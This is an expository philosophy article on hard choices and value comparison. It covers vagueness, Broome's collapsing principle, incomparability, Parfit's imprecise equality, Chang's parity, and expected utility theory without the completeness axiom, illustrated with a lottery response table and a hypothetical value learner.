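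A tenant clearly wants both a low rent and a short commute, but nothing settles how much rent a minute's travel is worth to them. Any figure from £8 to £12 a month per minute is admissible. Flat A is 20 minutes closer to work than flat B, so its shorter commute is worth between £160 and £240 a month. If A costs £200 a month more than B, it is indeterminate which flat the tenant prefers. If the landlord takes £20 off A's rent, the preference is still indeterminate, as in the cases behind the small-improvement argument. If A costs only £100 more, the tenant determinately prefers A.

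Elson uses a similar model to explain several facts about hard choices. Hard choices usually involve options with different strengths, because the weights don't matter otherwise. Many comparisons between such options are still easy, because one option ranks higher on every admissible weighting. Exact equality is rare, because the options would have to be equal on every admissible weighting, and A and B cannot be equal at both £8 and £12 a minute.

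Vague desires are different. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma's argument about welfare, someone wants a *tasteful* flat. Suppose they know that tastefulness is worth exactly £150 a month to them, and that they don't care how tasteful a flat is as long as it is tasteful. Flat C is clearly tasteful, flat D is a borderline case, and the two are otherwise alike. C is better for this person on some sharpenings of "tasteful" and equally good on the others, so D is not better on any of them.

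Here a small improvement to C does settle the matter, since taking a pound off its rent makes C better on every sharpening. If the pound comes off D's rent instead, D is better on some sharpenings but C is still better on others, and this holds for any discount below £150. Elson finds it slightly awkward to count one-sided cases like C and D as incommensurable, but accepts them because they are also puzzling to choose between.

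The lottery is more like the commute. The person wants the chance of £35 and dislikes the risk of getting only £17, but may have no settled rate for trading one against the other. The same account applies to goodness. If nothing fixes how much income and independence each contribute to a good career, it can be indeterminate whether law is a better career than music. Elson suggests that what is better for someone may depend on what they would choose in ideal circumstances, which may itself be indeterminate.

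### Broome's collapsing principle

Someone could accept that the edges of the imprecision interval are vague and still hold that in the middle of it the lottery and the money are determinately incommensurable. John Broome argued in 1997 that this combination is impossible. His argument depends on the *collapsing principle*, in which "F-er" stands for any comparative, such as "better" or "heavier":

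*If it is false that B is F-er than A, but not false that A is F-er than B, then it is true that A is F-er than B.*

Suppose, then, that every sum from £24 to £26 is determinately incommensurable with the lottery.

1. The top edge of this range is presumably vague. At £26.20, say, it is indeterminate whether the money is incommensurable with the lottery or already better.
2. So it is not false that £26.20 is better than the lottery.
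3. It is false that the lottery is better than £26.20, since the lottery is not better even than £26.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is true that £26.20 is better than the lottery.
5. So £26.20 was not a borderline case after all. The same goes for any other sum at the edge, which means that the range must end at an exact penny.
6. That is not believable, so there is no such range.

Broome supports the principle by comparing it to weighing. One object is heavier than another if the scales tip towards it even slightly, and there is a similar imbalance between the lottery and £26.20, because only the money might be better. Andersson describes a related case, in which a prize is meant for the better of two philosophers, Cleo and David. If you can deny that Cleo is better than David but cannot deny that David is better than Cleo, you ought to give David the prize, so David must be better.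 An opponent could reply that perhaps nobody should get it. It also seems possible to favour David because he cannot be worse than Cleo and may be better, even if he is not in fact better.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, notes that even if the principle is true, the argument does not rule out a range in which it is merely *indeterminate* whether the options are incommensurable. He also shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability.

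In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome restates the principle using "definitely" instead of truth and falsity. If A is definitely not F-er than B, but it is not definite that B is not F-er than A, then B is definitely F-er than A. He concedes that the principle has exceptions.

### The counterexamples

Erik Carlson compares two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. Being waterproof certainly doesn't make an alarm clock worse, so the ordinary clock is not better. But alarm clocks seldom get wet, so it may be indeterminate whether the waterproof one is better. The collapsing principle would nevertheless imply that it is better.

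Broome replied that no features can have indeterminate relevance in this way, since the principle rules them out. Cristian Constantinescu proposed instead to restrict the principle to comparisons that don't involve such features. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (Andersson 2015) defends one such strategy but concludes that the debate seems to reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle.

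Neither reply works against counterexamples in which the feature is clearly relevant. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, describes two cavaliers who are alike except that one is clearly not bald and the other is borderline bald. Baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, so it should be indeterminate whether the first man is the better cavalier, but the principle implies that he is. A defender could say that the second man must at least be balder, and therefore worse. But this assumes a version of the collapsing principle for single adjectives, and Gustafsson objects that similar counterexamples apply to that version.

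Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), imagines a traveller who prefers large countries to other countries but is otherwise indifferent to size. China is clearly large, Ireland clearly isn't, and France is borderline. Apart from size, the three are equally good destinations. On sharpenings of "large" that include France, France is better than Ireland, and on sharpenings that exclude it, the two are equally good. Ireland is never better, so by the collapsing principle France is definitely better than Ireland, and Elson infers that France must be large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France can't be large.

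Gustafsson objects that the contradiction depends on an extra assumption, that one of these countries can be better than another only if it is large and the other isn't. Perhaps being borderline large is enough to make France better than Ireland. Broome agrees with Elson in his 2022 chapter, and it seems anyone who uses sharpenings must too. On any sharpening that doesn't count France as large, France is no better than Ireland, so it is not *definitely* better, and the principle fails.

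Broome adds that Elson's example is highly contrived and he knows of no more natural property that works the same way. The desire for a tasteful flat seems to provide a more natural example. Flat D is definitely not better than flat C, and C may be better than D, but C is not definitely better.

Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, weaken the principle's conclusion from "F-er" to "either F-er or equally F". This avoids Elson's counterexample, because France is at least as good as Ireland on every sharpening. It would still rule out a range of determinate incommensurability. But someone who believes in that range thinks £26.20 may be neither better than the lottery nor equally good, so they have no reason to accept the weaker principle. Broome doesn't find it independently attractive either.

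Broome's complaint about exact boundaries also applies to his own account. If the collapsing principle applies to "definitely better" as well as to "better", there must be an exact penny at which the money becomes definitely better than the lottery. Broome accepts this as less bad than the alternative, but it weakens the sharp edge in step 5 as an objection to his opponents. He now holds only that the principle may be true in common cases and provides some evidence against determinate incommensurability, which is a much weaker claim than that vagueness rules it out.

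### The case without the principle

Elson's 2017 paper and Andersson's thesis both defend the vagueness account without the collapsing principle. Everyone has to accept that ordinary words are vague, and evaluative words inherit some of this vagueness. Elson gives the example of a king, a merchant and a pauper who each donate £5 a month to charity. The king is clearly rich and clearly stingy, and the pauper is clearly neither. The merchant is borderline rich, so it is hard to see how the merchant could be anything but borderline stingy. If vagueness of this kind already explains why some options are hard to rank, anyone who adds a further relation, such as incomparability or parity, should say what it explains that vagueness cannot.

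This is a good reason not to posit extra relations between options, but it does not count against the ignorance account, which posits none. Andersson accepts that ignorance explains some hard comparisons. He doubts that it explains all of them, for much the same reason as Chang. If it did, too many people would be mistaken when they judge that neither option is at least as good as the other.

Broome's newer argument concerns pairs of choices. In his example, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied France must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. One day he turns down a fairly safe passage, and the next day he accepts a more dangerous one. The person with the response table would do something similar if they turned down £26 to keep the lottery and then swapped the lottery for £24.50. They would end up £1.50 worse off than if they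 had taken the £26.

If both sums are determinately incommensurable with the lottery, each choice is permissible, and Broome finds no satisfactory explanation of what went wrong. But on the vagueness account, turning down the £26 was a mistake if the lottery is worth less than £26, and accepting £24.50 was a mistake if it is worth £26 or more. The person made at least one mistake on every sharpening, so they determinately made one, even if it is indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

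Ruth Chang, in her chapter of the 2022 collection, thinks this result counts against the vagueness account. She argues that people facing hard choices can change direction without being irrational, even if they end up somewhat worse off. This is plausible for someone who gives up interior design for a banking job slightly worse than one they had turned down, but less so for someone who simply loses £1.50. A defender of the vagueness account can also say that the designer's desires changed between the two choices, in which case each choice may have been right when they made it.

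### Whether hard choices are a matter of words

Chang's main objection is about settling borderline cases arbitrarily. In a thought experiment that Elson quotes, Jack has to sort people into bald and non-bald piles. Herbert is borderline bald, so Jack might as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But if they disagree about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, Chang thinks they have something to argue about.

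In her 2022 chapter she adds that stipulating that one of two careers is better leaves open how they really compare. She says this is true even of trivial cases, such as a teacher's comparison of two children's finger paintings, so high stakes alone don't explain it. She also thinks it doesn't help to place the vagueness in the world instead of in language, because stipulation would settle that kind of vagueness too.

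Elson replies that if Jack and Jill know all the facts and agree that neither artist is determinately more creative, they have nothing left to dispute. He also offers a closer comparison, in which two admissions officers have one university place left. One candidate has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. Their instructions might be to admit the better candidate, or to admit the one with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially" less volunteering. The first instruction calls for a judgement of value and the second contains a vague word, but in either case the officers may have to pick arbitrarily. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, similarly argues that the features Chang finds in choices between conflicting values also appear in indeterminate choices that involve no such conflict.

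Andersson suggests that people are reluctant to toss a coin because they don't know whether the case is indeterminate or one career is in fact better. Chang has also argued that hard comparisons do not feel like borderline cases. Gustafsson rejects both this argument and the one about how people resolve hard comparisons. How a comparison feels is fairly weak evidence, since it may be difficult to distinguish the thought that neither option is better from the thought that neither is determinately better.

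Chang is right that relabelling a career does not make it any better, but her objection has less force when the indeterminacy lies in a person's desires. If the tenant announces that a minute's travel is worth £9 a month but feels the same as before, the choice between the flats is still open. If they come to care about the commute that much, they have made up their mind, and flat B, at £200 less, is now better for them. They have formed a new preference, not discovered an old one or merely redefined a word.

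## Incomparability, rough equality and parity

If the ignorance account is right, an adviser who knew everything about the lottery and about the person with the response table could say exactly what the lottery is worth to that person. If the vagueness account is right, the adviser would know that nothing settles the exact sum. Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Ruth Chang accept the conclusion of the small-improvement argument. They think that for at least some hard comparisons, it is plainly false that either option is better or that the two are equally good. They disagree about whether the adviser could say anything more about how the options compare.

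### Raz's incomparability

On Raz's account, there is nothing more to say about how incomparable options compare. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) explains incomparability by distinguishing positive value relations from negative ones. Positive relations, such as "better than" or "a whole lot worse than", describe how two things compare, while negative relations, such as "not worse than", only rule out a way they could compare. Two options are incomparable if only negative relations hold between them. If careers in law and music are incomparable, neither is better, they are not equally good, and there is nothing more to know about how they rank, so even an omniscient adviser could not rank them.

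According to Raz, the mark of incommensurability is that one option can improve without becoming better than the other. Rabinowicz notes that Raz did not expect to find this mark in every case. Two options might be unequal, with neither better than the other, even though any improvement to one would make it the better option. So two options that lack the mark are not necessarily equal.

Raz also argued that some relationships depend on people refusing to make certain comparisons. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, he thought that money should not be compared with time with one's spouse, and that the relationship consists partly in believing that the two cannot be exchanged. This might explain why some people refuse to put a price on something, but the person with the response table readily says that the lottery is worth more than £23 and less than £27.

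Most people who find law and music hard to compare would also agree that a good career in law is better than a hopeless one in music. A defender of incomparability can reply that options can be compared when they are far apart but not when they are close. But then comparison fails exactly where the options are most nearly matched, which is strange. Parfit and Chang both think that some positive relation holds between closely matched options.

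### Griffin's and Parfit's rough equality

Philosophers who treat *rough equality* as a separate relation use it for options that are close in value when neither is even slightly better and they are not exactly equal. In everyday use, by contrast, two roughly equal piles of coins may differ by a penny. James Griffin used the term in *Well-Being* (1986), though perhaps not in the philosophers' sense described here. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, suspects that Griffin meant a kind of indeterminacy, which would bring him closer to the vagueness account.

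In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Chang quotes, Parfit says that rough comparability is sometimes just a result of ignorance and sometimes intrinsic. His example of the intrinsic kind is the novelist Proust and the poet Keats. He asks whether one of them must have been the greater writer, or both exactly equally great, and answers that there could not be such precision, even in principle. But he adds that some poets are greater writers than some novelists, and greater by more or less, so poets and novelists are comparable.

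In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) describes comparisons as "imprecise" instead of "rough". He says that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", and not a result of vague concepts or ignorance. An adviser with full knowledge could therefore report that two options are *imprecisely equally good*.

Parfit counts two things as imprecisely equally good if neither is better and there could be a third thing that is better or worse than one of them but not the other. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful one. Chang points out that incomparable options fit this description too, so Parfit needs to add that the options are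 comparable.

An option can therefore be better in one way and not worse in any other without being better overall. If a legal career pays more than a philosophical one and is not worse in any other way, it still may not be better overall.

Parfit thinks people resist this because they picture value as a position on a line. Suppose a sure sum rises smoothly from £17 to £35. If its value and the lottery's value are both points on a line, the sum must at some moment be exactly as valuable as the lottery. Parfit denies that this must happen if the two things are qualitatively very different. His example is two painful ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity, where he says no scale fixes how much length makes up for how much intensity. Perhaps no scale fixes how much certainty makes up for a smaller prize, either. But the lottery and the sure sum are both ways of getting money, so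 they differ much less than a poet and a novelist do, and Parfit's reason for expecting imprecision is weaker here.

Parfit's main argument compares Einstein with Bach. You might think it makes no sense to ask which was the greater genius. Parfit would then point out that Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein a greater genius than many bad composers. You would then accept that scientists and composers are comparable, but you still wouldn't believe that Einstein and Bach might be precisely equally great.

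This seems right, but it counts only against exact equality, which defenders of the ignorance account also think unlikely. One of the two could still have been slightly greater, even if no one could tell which. Parfit allows that one may have been "imprecisely greater" but finds it more plausible that they were imprecisely equal. The example gives no further reason to think they were.

Parfit also allows for vagueness. He describes zones in which things are imprecisely equally good, bounded by zones in which it is indeterminate whether one is better or the two are imprecisely equal. In the response table, sums around £25 would definitely be imprecisely equal to the lottery, while sums near the edges of the interval would be indeterminate cases. John Broome argued that imprecise equality and vagueness cannot be combined in this way, but his argument depends on the collapsing principle, which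 has clear counterexamples.

### Chang's parity

Chang's best-known example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither was more creative than the other, and they were not exactly equally creative. Many philosophers would conclude that they are incomparable, because they assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. Chang calls this assumption the *Trichotomy Thesis*, and argues that it is not true by definition.

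She imagines two people comparing the fish they have caught. One says the fish are equally good. The other has no concept of equality and insists that one fish must be better than the other, worse than it, or incomparable with it. This person seems to have overlooked a way in which fish can compare, not just to be using the word "comparable" differently. People who believe the Trichotomy Thesis may have overlooked one too.

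To show that they have, Chang offers the *chaining argument*, which *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) sets out in detail. It involves an imaginary, very bad sculptor called Talentlessi.

1. Mozart was not more creative than Michelangelo, not less creative, and not exactly as creative.
2. Mozart was much more creative than Talentlessi, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. There is a chain of possible sculptors leading from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each is slightly more creative than the last in a single respect.
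4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor after Talentlessi, and with the one after that, and eventually with Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but not as better, worse or equal. They must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls *parity*.

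A similar argument applies to the response table. The lottery is better than £17, so the two are comparable. If adding a penny to the sum never makes the two incomparable, the lottery is also comparable with £25. If it is not better than, worse than or equal to £25, the two are on a par. However, Chang applies step 4 only to things that are valuable in very different ways, and it is debatable whether a lottery and a sum of money are different enough.

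If Chang is right, the adviser could give a complete answer by saying that the options are on a par, because parity is as determinate a relation as being better. Someone who calls parity a kind of "indeterminacy" can therefore mean only that the options are not ranked as better, worse or equal, which is not what defenders of the vagueness account mean by the word.

Chang describes parity as an evaluative difference that has a size but no direction. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, so there is a real difference between them, but it does not favour either. She compares this to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles whichever way you travel.

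Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that one city cannot have more distance than another, in the way that one thing can be heavier or better than another. If Chang means that the two artists differ in the quality of their creativity and not its amount, Carlson thinks this sounds more like incomparability. He proposes a definition that uses only the relation "better than". Roughly, two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and *almost* better than the other. (A third option that is worse than one and almost worse than the other would also do.)

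On this definition, £25 is on a par with the lottery, considering only the sums in the response table. £26.50 is better than £25. It is not better than the lottery, but every higher sum in the table is, so £26.50 is almost better than the lottery. Carlson's definition clarifies the structure of parity, but he still relies on the chaining argument to show that options with this structure are comparable. He acknowledges that a committed believer in the Trichotomy Thesis would refuse to infer "£26.50 is comparable with the lottery" from "£27 is comparable with the lottery".

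### Whether the chaining argument works

Elson objects that the chaining argument looks like a sorites, such as the argument that a millionaire is not rich because an extra pound never makes anyone rich. Chang anticipated the comparison and replied that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that the two could be definitely incomparable while it is vague where along the chain the incomparable sculptors begin. Step 4 would then seem true for the same reason as "an extra pound never makes anyone rich".

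If the incomparable sculptors begin at an exact point, the argument is not a sorites. But then step 4 denies that there is such a point, and someone who thinks there is one has no reason to accept that step. Elson concludes that, either way, the chaining argument adds nothing to whatever case Chang can make for step 4.

In a note to her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang replies that Elson's objection requires "comparable" to be vague while "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all precise, which she finds implausible. But the objection doesn't require this. On the view Elson describes, some sculptors are borderline cases between being less creative than Mozart and being incomparable with him, so "less creative" is vague there too. Michelangelo can still be clearly incomparable with Mozart.

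Elson himself suggests a better defence of Chang. We know that the argument about riches goes wrong somewhere, because a millionaire is obviously rich, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Elson therefore admits he has not shown that the chaining argument is a sorites, or that parity does not exist. Chang still has to give people who believe in incomparability a reason to accept step 4.

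Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), argues that step 4 may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. In a passage that Chang quotes, he says that every difference can be seen as made up of small differences in single respects. If so, and if step 4 held everywhere, Mozart would be comparable with everyone who could be reached from Talentlessi by small steps, which might mean every creative person. Chang replies that she never claimed that step 4 held everywhere, but applies it to a limited set of cases and asks readers to judge whether Mozart and Michelangelo are one of them. One good case would be enough to show that parity exists, but the argument then depends almost entirely on readers' intuitions about that case.

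Chang must also accept that small changes can affect how things compare, because at some point along the chain the sculptors stop being less creative than Mozart and become on a par with him. She thinks losing comparability would be a much bigger change, because there would no longer be any evaluative difference, not even a difference of zero. This is some reason to treat the two changes differently, but it probably won't persuade someone who already believes in incomparability.

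### How parity differs from Parfit's relation

Parfit and Chang agree that many differences in value have no exact size. In Chang's example, achieving a lifetime goal does far more for your life than a gourmet meal, but it makes no sense to say the goal does 6.4 times as much. Chang thinks they differ over the Trichotomy Thesis. In conversation, Parfit sometimes listed six relations: precisely better, worse and equally good, and imprecisely better, worse and equally good. This suggests that he kept the usual three relations and allowed each to be imprecise.

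Chang objects that being imprecisely equal is not a way of being equal, although being imprecisely better is a way of being better. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but this can fail for imprecise equality, as it does with the doctor and the two writers. Everything is also equal to itself, but not imprecisely so. Parfit's relation must therefore be a fourth relation alongside the usual three, and Chang recommends calling it parity.

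She also thinks very different things can sometimes be equal in the ordinary sense. Coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be equally enjoyable if enjoyment is so coarse that any improvement to one would make it better than the other.

Chang admits that her evidence for reading Parfit this way is mostly circumstantial. If she has misread him, their views may differ little except in name. Her objection still shows that imprecise equality cannot be a kind of equality, whatever Parfit intended.

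Chrisoula Andreou, in another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that options can be on a par without being roughly equal. If two options are roughly equal, anything considerably better than one should also be better than the other. Andreou imagines someone choosing between spending a summer volunteering at a homeless shelter and spending it finishing a philosophy book. Also fostering a needy child would make the volunteering summer much better, but perhaps still not better than the writing summer. Andreou suggests that such options can belong to the same broad grade, as very different pieces of work sometimes do, without being close in value.

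If she is right, even a very wide imprecision interval is compatible with parity. Rough equality fits narrow intervals better. It could describe someone who is unsure whether they prefer the lottery to offers between £23.50 and £26.50, but hardly someone who is still unsure after the offer has doubled.

### From value to preference

Chang treats value as distinct from preference. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity even if you would much rather listen to Mozart than look at a statue. Parity between two options therefore does not by itself imply anything about what a person prefers.

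Rabinowicz provides one, building on work by Joshua Gert from 2004. He analyses value relations by asking which preferences are permissible:

| How A and B compare | Attitudes a person may have |
|---|---|
| A is better | only a preference for A |
| A and B are equally good | only indifference |
| A and B are on a par | a preference for A or a preference for B, and in some cases also indifference or no preference |
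| A and B are incomparable | only a lack of any preference or indifference |

Rabinowicz uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one option over the other, not a judgement that it is better. If a preference were such a judgement, someone who knew that two options were on a par would contradict that knowledge by preferring either of them.

In one of his examples, there are exactly three permissible ways to rank Mozart, Michelangelo and a slightly improved Mozart. Imagine that three people each adopt one:

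- Anna puts the improved Mozart first, then Mozart, then Michelangelo.
- Ben puts Michelangelo first, then the improved Mozart, then Mozart.
- Clara puts the improved Mozart first and is indifferent between the other two.

The improved Mozart is better than the original, because Anna, Ben and Clara all rank him higher. Michelangelo is on a par with both Mozarts, because Anna and Ben disagree about him and both rankings are permissible. But each of the three people has complete and precise preferences.

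The same is possible with the lottery. Suppose people may permissibly value it at any sum from £23.50 to £26.50. Every sum between those limits is then on a par with the lottery. One person might still value it at exactly £24.80 and another at £25.60, while a third has no exact value for it. An adviser who knew only that the lottery and £25 were on a par could not tell whether the person they were advising had an exact value for the lottery, or what it was.

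Gert proposed representing parity by giving each option a range of values, with one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity cannot be represented in this way, and Rabinowicz also rejects Gert's model. To see the problem, suppose an improved Mozart is better than Mozart and an improved Michelangelo is better than Michelangelo, but every composer is on a par with every sculptor. Each improved artist's whole range must then lie above the original artist's. If Mozart's range has the higher top, the improved Mozart's whole range also lies above Michelangelo's. Otherwise, the improved Michelangelo's whole range lies above Mozart's. Either way, one composer and one sculptor are not on a par. Rankings like Anna's and Ben's avoid this problem because each compares all the artists at once.

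An imprecise preference does not show that the options are on a par, either. Someone may have no preference because they haven't thought about the choice or don't realise that one option is better. Rabinowicz calls the absence of both preference and indifference a *preferential gap*. Someone with a gap will choose if they have to, but choosing does not resolve the conflict they experience between reasons. The person with the response table might be in this position when they take the money at £24.50.

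Having a gap is not always permissible. Rabinowicz counts fifteen possible combinations of permissible attitudes, four of which are forms of parity. Two of those forms rule out a gap, so someone with a gap ought to form a preference or, if permitted, be indifferent. If the options are incomparable, it is a mistake to prefer either. Rabinowicz is not sure that options are ever incomparable when both have the kind of value in question, but he suggests that they may be in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her children will live.

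Raz says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang criticises this as double counting. She argues that if the want matters, it should have counted in the original comparison, and if it doesn't, bringing it in changes the question. But even if Chang is right about what makes the choice rational, a person can still definitely want the pear when neither fruit is better.

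So parity explains the "not sure" rows only if something like it also holds among the person's own attitudes. Chang suggests this in her 2002 paper, saying that a person can have attitudes to a choice other than preferring one option, preferring the other or being indifferent. The person in the example might have such an attitude towards the lottery and £25, and would then have no hidden preference between them. But that is a claim about the person's psychology, and comparing Mozart with Michelangelo does little to support it.

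### Creating a preference by committing

Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can give themselves most reason to choose one of them. She distinguishes *given* reasons, which do not depend on the person's will, from *will-based* reasons, which people create by committing themselves. Suppose your given reasons for becoming a lawyer or a philosopher are on a par. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that you can put yourself behind the financial security of a legal career, as people do with a cause or someone they love. You then have a new reason to become a lawyer, and perhaps more reason to become a lawyer than a philosopher. Someone else in the same position might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy instead.

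A commitment of this kind differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also does not bind you in the future, so you can undo it a moment later if you no longer stand behind it. Chang thinks people can create reasons only within the limits their given reasons set, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder just by willing it. People can also *drift*, which means choosing an option without committing to it, for example because it is the easiest path or will please their parents. Chang thinks that drifting is rational too when the options are on a par.

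Chang argues that people can create reasons by an act of will, odd as that may seem. If all our reasons came from outside us, she says, we could only discover what we ought to do and would have no part in deciding it. Her complaint against Raz might seem to apply to her own view, since financial security already counted in favour of law before you committed to it. She would answer that the same fact can give you two reasons if they have different sources, one in the facts and one in your will. Raz could perhaps defend the pear in a similar way. Someone who doubts that a commitment creates a reason can still accept that it creates a preference.

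A precise preference that appears later may therefore be new. Suppose that in the spring someone cannot choose between interior design and banking, and a higher salary in banking does not settle it. Over the summer they commit to the autonomy that design would give them, and by autumn they firmly prefer design, even to the better-paid banking job. On Chang's account, they may have had no such preference in the spring, though it would be natural to say they had wanted to be a designer all along. They could just as rationally have committed to banking.

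Drifting also makes choices harder to interpret. Two students might send identical applications to law school, one after committing to law and the other after drifting into it. The application is not good evidence that the drifter prefers law, and it does not show that the committed student preferred law before committing.

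## The same range as a probability distribution and as a set of utilities

The accounts disagree about whether the person with the response table has a precise preference, but they can all describe that person with the same family of utility functions. A *utility function* gives each prize a number. Someone who follows standard decision theory prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, where each prize's number is weighted by its chance. On the ignorance account, one function in the family is the person's own, so it makes sense to ask how probable each one is. The family is just a set, without probabilities, on the no-hidden-ranking accounts, because no single function is the right one.

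One suitable family, for prizes *x* between £17 and £35, is

*u*(*x*) = ((*x* − 17) / 18)^*a*

The exponent *a* measures the person's attitude to risk. If *a* is 1, every extra pound counts the same and the lottery is worth its average payout of £27.80. If *a* is lower, the first few pounds above £17 count for more, so the person is more cautious. Every function in the family gives £17 a utility of 0 and £35 a utility of 1, so the lottery, with its 60% chance of £35, always has a utility of 0.6.

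If *a* can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, the lottery is worth between £23.48 and £26.51, which is almost exactly the person's imprecision interval.

| Sure sum | Utility if *a* = 0.5 | Utility if *a* = 0.8 | Compared with the lottery's 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £23 | 0.577 | 0.415 | lower on both |
| £25 | 0.667 | 0.523 | higher on one, lower on the other |
| £25.50 | 0.687 | 0.549 | higher on one, lower on the other |
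| £27 | 0.745 | 0.625 | higher on both |

The other functions give utilities between these. If the person prefers one option to another only when every function gives the first a higher utility, the set reproduces their answers in all 37 rows.

### Utility theory without completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in 1944, suggested that a theory without completeness would need many-dimensional utility, but they did not work it out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that still uses a single utility function. If a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. Aumann's 1964 correction added conditions that one of the theorems needed.

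Averaging all the functions in the example, with equal weight on each value of *a*, gives a single function that values the lottery at about £25.17. It correctly ranks £27 above the lottery and £23 below it, but it also ranks £25.50 above the lottery, which the person does not. Nobody could tell from this function whether the person was unsure over a range of £3 or valued the lottery at exactly £25.17.

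Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the whole set instead. They drop completeness and retain transitivity, along with three other standard requirements:

- *Reflexivity*: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- *Independence*: if one lottery is at least as good as another, this remains true after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
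- *Continuity*: if each lottery in a sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in a second sequence, and both sequences approach a limit, the first limit is at least as good as the second.

They prove that preferences over lotteries meet these requirements exactly when there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E_*p*(*u*) ≥ E_*q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

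where E_*p*(*u*) is the average utility of *p*. The person strictly prefers *p* if, in addition, at least one function gives it a higher average. The theorem covers any compact range of prizes, such as all sums from £17 to £35.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. As in ordinary utility theory, multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Including in the set a weighted average of functions already there also makes no difference. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from such changes and their limits.

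This uniqueness requires preferences over all the lotteries, not just those in one response table. The functions with *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8 alone would produce the same seven unsure rows as the whole family, but they would rank some other pairs of lotteries that the family leaves unranked.

Independence is more controversial when preferences are incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, given a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with another plausible principle, negative dominance. Negative dominance requires that if a person prefers one gamble to another, they prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

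To see the conflict, imagine someone who has no settled rate for trading apples against oranges. They give each apple a weight of *w* and each orange 1 − *w*, where *w* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. They can have a bag of four apples and four oranges, or toss a coin for ten apples or ten oranges. On every weighting, the bag is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth 5 on average, so the set representation implies that they prefer the toss. But ten apples are worth only 3 if *w* is 0.3, and ten oranges are worth only 3 if *w* is 0.7. The person therefore prefers the toss to the bag without preferring either possible result of the toss to the bag.

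This is not a problem for the ignorance account. Whatever the true weight is, one of the two results is better than the bag, even if the person does not know which. A defender of the vagueness account can say that, on every sharpening, one of the two results is better. That claim is harder to accept if the person definitely has no preference between the bag and ten apples, or between the bag and ten oranges. All the accounts can use the set, but it suits incomparability and parity less well, and their defenders may prefer to give up independence.

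### What a probability adds

Suppose a *value learner*, a system or analyst that infers what people want from their choices and statements, has to recommend either the lottery or a sure sum. If it accepts the ignorance account, it might treat the lottery's true value as equally likely to be anywhere from £23.50 to £26.50. The chance that £25 is better than the lottery is then £1.50 / £3, or 1/2, and the chance that £25.50 is better is £2 / £3, or 2/3.

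The learner also needs to consider how much a mistake would cost. The simplest assumption is that money counts linearly, so that taking £25.50 when the lottery is worth £26 costs the person 50p. The lottery is worth £25 on average, so taking £25.50 instead gains the person 50p on average, and the learner should recommend it. (Linearity here applies only to the size of mistakes. If the person also treated money linearly when taking risks, the lottery would be worth £27.80 to them.)

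| Sure sum | Probability that it is better than the lottery | Average gain from taking it | With the bare set |
|---|---|---|---|
| £24.50 | 1/3 | −50p | no ranking |
| £25 | 1/2 | 0 | no ranking |
| £25.50 | 2/3 | 50p | no ranking |
| £26 | 5/6 | £1 | no ranking |
| £27 | 1 | £2 | money preferred |

Both learners have the same range of values and differ only in whether they assign probabilities to it. For the learner who does, £25 is a toss-up with the lottery, so an extra 50p is a reason to take the money. The learner who has only the set of utilities also ranks £25.50 above £25, but no increase changes how the money compares with the lottery until the offer passes £26.50.

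The learner could just as well have treated every value of *a* from 0.5 to 0.8 as equally likely. The chance that £25.50 is better would then be 60% instead of 67%, and the lottery would be worth £25.13 on average. If the sure sum were £25.10, a learner with these weights would recommend the lottery, while the first would recommend the money. If the lottery has a true value, enough good evidence would eventually make their estimates converge.

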